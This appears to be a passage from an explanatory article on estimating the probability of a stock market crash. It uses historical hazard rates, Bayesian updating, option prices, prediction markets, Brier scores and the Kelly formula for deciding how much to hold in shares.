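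In *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2016) studied 26 years of survey answers and found that investors put the probability of a crash far above the historical rate. Investors gave higher probabilities when the financial press drew attention to bad market events, and after earthquakes, which provide no information about share prices. In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, the same economists later used a language model to measure the emotions in respondents' written comments. They linked strong negative feelings to the part of the crash estimates that fundamentals didn't explain.

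Elm Wealth's readers put the chance of a 30% stock market fall within a year at 30.5% on average, while the firm estimated 8%, according to *Our Readers' Expectations of a Stock Market Crash* (2025). About 820 of them answered again after reading the firm's analysis, and their average dropped from 34% to 20%. Looking up how often something has happened seems to correct much of the error.

A forecaster who is worried about AI shares should therefore write down the historical rate before reading the news.

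### A yearly rate instead of a date

Twenty-two falls of at least 20% in almost 146 years is about 15 per century. Schaeffer's Investment Research counts 15 such falls between 1929 and early 2025, which gives a similar rate. The forecaster can therefore start with a hazard rate of 15% a year. If *h* is the hazard rate and stays constant, the chance of at least one fall within *n* years is:

**1 − (1 − *h*)^*n***

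If the chance of a fall is a constant 15% a year, the chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.85⁵ = 56%, and the median wait is just over four years. The chance of three years in a row without a fall is 0.85³ = 61%, so such a run is only weak evidence against the forecast. It doesn't make a fall "overdue" either, because the chance in the fourth year is still 15%.

The 56% estimate is probably too low. The historical figure was 63% even with monthly averages, partly because a period that starts halfway through a long decline can still include a further fall of 20%. The record after high CAPEs also suggests a higher rate, although it includes few cases. A rate of 20% a year would give 67% over five years.

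Quiet years should still lower the estimate somewhat, because nobody knows the true hazard rate. Suppose it is equally likely to be 5% or 25% a year, so the average is 15%. The chance of three quiet years in a row is 86% at the lower rate and 42% at the higher one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lower rate is the true one rises from 50% to 67%, and the average drops to 0.67 × 5% + 0.33 × 25% = 11.6%.

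| Quiet years so far | Rate is certainly 15% | Rate is 10% or 20% | Rate is 5% or 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 14.1% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 15.0% | 13.6% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 15.0% | 12.4% | 6.7% |

The less certain forecasters are about the chance of a crash at the start, the more they should lower their estimate after each year without one. Someone who has given the same high probability every year for a decade is acting as if the annual rate of crashes were known exactly. But if prices have risen much faster than earnings during the quiet years, that is a separate reason to raise the estimate.

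The forecast should also change once prices begin to fall. Only a third of the corrections that Larkin counted became bear markets, but the odds rise as prices fall further. Christians (2025), in *Teetering on the edge of a bear market*, looked at 15 earlier cases since 1929 when the S&P 500 had fallen more than 15% from a record. In 80% of them, the fall reached 20%.

### Probabilities from option prices

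A put option gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it works like insurance against a fall. Its price roughly reflects how likely traders think a crash is. On 5 December 2025, when the S&P 500 stood at 6,870, an option to sell it at 4,800 about a year later cost 74 points.

Elm Wealth turned such prices into a probability. The firm averaged the volatility implied by this option and by one near the current index level, which gave 24.3%. It then cut the figure by a tenth, to 21.9%, because option sellers charge more than the fair price for taking on risk. With an expected price gain *m* of 4.5% and volatility *σ*, the chance of ending the year at least 30% lower is:

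**N[(ln 0.7 − *m* + *σ*² / 2) / *σ*] = N(−1.72) ≈ 4%**

N is the normal distribution's cumulative probability. The question was whether the market would be down 30% at any time during the year, not just at the end. Once the market falls to that level, it is about equally likely to finish the year above or below it, so the firm doubled the 4% year-end probability to 8%.

Without the adjustments for risk, the result would have been 14%. The unadjusted figure includes the extra amount investors pay for a payout that arrives in a crash, when money is scarce. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis publishes unadjusted probabilities for moves of 20% in the S&P 500 over the coming year. Its *Current and Historical Market-Based Probabilities* explains that policymakers may prefer them because they combine the chance of an event with how much money would be worth if it happened. Someone who wants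 only the chance has to adjust them for risk.

Martin and Shi (2025) found in *Forecasting Crashes with a Smile* that unadjusted option-based probabilities severely overstate the risk of a crash in individual shares during crises.

Someone who worries about valuations may also think that option prices understate the risk of a large fall. In August 2017, GMO's James Montier noted that option prices implied only about a 10% chance that US shares would fall by 25% or more within a year, which he said "seems very low" (Josh 2017, *Chart o' the Day*). No such fall came within the year. That outcome doesn't support the view that 10% was far too low, though a single year can't show that it was correct.

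### Forecasts made in 2026

Good Judgment Open's *When will the S&P 500 Index close down 20% or more* (2025) comes close to the forecaster's first question. The site combines the forecasts of its users. The index must close at least 20% below its all-time closing high, which may be a high set after the question opened, and the deadline is the end of 2027. These were the combined forecasts on 11 March 2026, when the US was at war with Iran:

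| Date of first such close | Forecast | Chance if none had happened before | As a yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 16 April 2026 | 19% | 19% | about 90% |
| 16 April – 18 August 2026 | 12% | 15% | 37% |
| 19 August – 21 December 2026 | 9% | 13% | 33% |
| 22 December 2026 – 25 April 2027 | 7% | 12% | 30% |
| 26 April – 28 August 2027 | 5% | 9% | 25% |
| 29 August – 31 December 2027 | 3% | 6% | 17% |
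| Not before 2028 | 45% | – | – |

Expressed as yearly rates, the forecasts imply that the risk was several times as high in the first five weeks as in any later period. Some extra risk makes sense in a war, but a yearly rate of 90% is six times the long-run average. Users probably thought about each window separately without converting their answers into rates.

No such close had happened by 4 December 2026, so most of the probability for 2026 had expired. If the index reaches 21 December without one, 15% remains for a fall in 2027 and 45% for no fall before 2028. If the forecaster's views don't otherwise change, the chance of a fall by the end of 2027 is then 15 / 60 = 25%. This is higher than the forecaster's 15%, but the index was already well below its October record.

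Other forecasts moved quickly as prices changed. On the play-money site Manifold, the chance of a 20% closing fall by 30 June was about 52% in mid-April and 17% in early May (*Will the S&P 500 enter bear market territory*). Very few people took part, and the fall didn't happen. On the real-money exchange Kalshi, the chance of the S&P 500 rising above 8,000 during 2026 dropped from 72% on 13 October to 6% on 20 November (EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026)). By then the index needed to gain almost 16% in under six weeks to reach 8,000. These markets summarise the current situation well, but their odds moved with share prices and gave no early warning.

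On 10 October, odds on the betting site Polymarket implied a 6% chance that the "AI bubble" would burst by the end of the year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). The autumn slump in chip shares may make that figure look too low, depending on how the bet defines "burst".

Metaculus' *Will the S&P 500 rise or fall more than 15%* asks whether the index will move that much in a single day during the 2020s. In October 2025, its forecasters put the chance at 22%. The index has moved that much on only two days since 1928, rising in 1933 and crashing in 1987, which suggests a chance of roughly 8% for the four years that remained. Even people who practise forecasting seem to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, though less than the investors in the Yale survey.

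### Averaging over the baselines

A forecast of ten-year returns depends mainly on where the CAPE ends up, and the forecaster doesn't know which baseline is right. The forecaster can give each baseline a weight, average the resulting forecasts using those weights, and update the weights with Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Using only the most plausible baseline would ignore what is known about the others.

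The returns below are the ones calculated earlier for September 2026, and the weights are invented. The last column assumes that each forecast has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points a year.

| CAPE after ten years | Weight | Real return per year | Chance of losing purchasing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40.3 | 25% | 2.6% | 26% |
| 27.5 | 50% | −1.2% | 62% |
| 17.39 | 25% | −5.5% | 92% |
| Weighted average | – | −1.3% | 60% |

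Using all three baselines gives almost the same average return as using the middle one alone, but the 95% range is wider, at about −11% to 8% a year instead of about −9% to 7%.

A forecaster who trusts high valuations more might use weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, which give a 47% chance of a loss. Reversing those weights gives 73%. People who disagree strongly about the baseline can therefore give fairly similar answers, and they can see how much of the difference comes from the weights.

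### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score. For each question, it takes the difference between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and squares it. The final score is the average over all *N* questions:

**Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²**

A Brier score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose a crash comes in the last of five years. Someone who forecast a 90% chance of a crash every year scores 0.81 in each of the four years without one and 0.01 in the last, for an average of 0.65. Someone who forecast 15% every year scores 0.0225 four times and 0.7225 once, for an average of 0.16. The first person will probably get more attention after the crash, although the second made much better forecasts.

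A year has passed since Elm Wealth and its readers forecast the chance of a 30% fall in the S&P 500. The index did not fall that far, so the firm's forecast of 8% has a Brier score of 0.006, and the readers' average of 30.5% has a score of 0.093.

*The S&P 500 will drop below 3029 before July 16*, a blog post from July 2021, assigned a 65% probability to a 30% fall within a year. The index fell, but not nearly that far, so the forecast's squared error was 0.42. A forecast at the historical rate of 7% would have had a squared error of 0.005. The author later judged the forecast right in direction but wrong in magnitude, and thought it might be wrong only about the timing if the index fell below 3,029 in the next few years. The index's low in October 2022 was 3,577. The author deserves credit for stating a level, a date and a probability, which allowed others to check the result.

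One weakness of the score is that complacent forecasters look best until a crash arrives, because a forecast of 0% beats every other forecast in a quiet year. Another is that it takes a long time to separate similar forecasts. If the true rate is 15%, a few years are usually enough to show that a constant forecast of 90% is too high, but distinguishing 15% from 10% with reasonable confidence would take roughly 800 years. Forecasters can learn faster by also answering questions about other markets and smaller falls.

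### Deciding how much to hold

Investors don't need to know when prices will fall to decide how much to hold in shares. A formula published in 1956 by John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, finds the holding that makes money grow fastest in the long run. If *μ* is the yearly return expected above cash, *σ* the volatility and *f* the share of wealth invested, growth above the return on cash is approximately *fμ* − *f*²*σ*² / 2. This is highest when:

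***f* = *μ* / *σ*²**

With an expected excess return of 5% and volatility of 16%, the formula gives a stock holding of 0.05 / 0.0256 = 195% of the investor's wealth, so the investor would have to borrow almost as much as they own. Most people would find this far too risky. Holding half as much, or 98%, gives up a quarter of the extra growth and halves the swings. If the expected excess return drops to 2%, half the formula's amount is 39%.

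The weighted forecast does not support 2%. It put the real return on shares at −1.3% a year, while inflation-protected government bonds paid about 2.9% in September. Kelly's formula uses the average of single-year returns, which is about 1.3 points higher than this compound rate, so the expected excess return is roughly −3%. Taken literally, this means owning no shares.

Leaving the market entirely would be a very bold response to valuation forecasts that have been far too low since 2009. If the forecaster gives the valuation forecast of −3% a weight of 40% and a long-run excess return of 5% the other 60%, the combined forecast is an excess return of 1.8%, or about 2%. The investor then cuts the holding in shares from 98% to around 39%. The 40% weight is a judgement, and another reasonable person might choose 20% and hold about two thirds in shares.

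The crash probability doesn't appear in the formula. Elm Wealth points out that the best holding hardly depends on it once the expected return and the volatility are fixed. Both already include the effect of possible crashes.

### When the inputs are wrong

Nobody knows the expected excess return to within 3 percentage points, so the forecaster should check how much an error in the estimate would cost. The next table gives the long-run growth above cash, in percentage points a year, for an investor who follows the half-strength rule.

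| | True excess return is 5% | True excess return is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Investor expects 5% and holds 98% | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Investor expects 2% and holds 39% | 1.8 | 0.6 |

Mistaken pessimism lowers growth by almost 2 points a year. Mistaken optimism doesn't lower growth in this example, but it exposes the investor to two and a half times the volatility for almost no extra reward. Optimism is much more dangerous at full strength. An investor who holds 195% in stocks when the true excess return is 2% will trail cash by about 1 point a year.

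The size of the holding also depends on volatility. If volatility is 20% instead of 16%, an expected excess return of 5% justifies a half-strength holding of only 63%. Volatility usually rises in a crash, so an investor who updates the estimate every month will sell after prices have already dropped. Using a long-run average avoids this problem.

### Are such forecasts too vague to use?

A single forecast of "a 56% chance within five years" lets the forecaster claim success whatever happens, as people who have to make decisions often complain. Publishing a series of forecasts solves this, because they can be scored together against what happened. Decision-makers can also use probabilities to choose a definite action when the costs are clear.

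In an example from Elm Wealth, insuring shares for a year against losses beyond 30% cost about 1% of their value in December 2025. The option would pay 28.4% on average if the market ended the year below that level, which was about half as likely as the market touching that level at some point in the year. The insurance therefore broke even if the probability of touching it was about 7%, since 3.5% × 28.4% ≈ 1%, and was roughly fairly priced at 8%. Elm Wealth calculated that a typical investor who put that probability at 30% should spend 2.7% of their wealth on such options, and suggested that readers who were unwilling to do so might not really believe their own estimates.

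The complaint is more reasonable from people who can't act in small steps. The owner of a private company has to decide whether to list its shares this year or wait, and a 15% chance per year doesn't help much with that choice. A fund manager may also lose clients after making a sensible partial cut to share holdings, as GMO did after making larger cuts.

For many households, the date they need the money matters more than the date of the crash. If the chance of a 20% fall is 15% each year, the chance of one within two years is 28%. A family that plans to buy a house in late 2028 therefore has good reason to keep the deposit out of shares, even if the market turns out to have been fairly priced.
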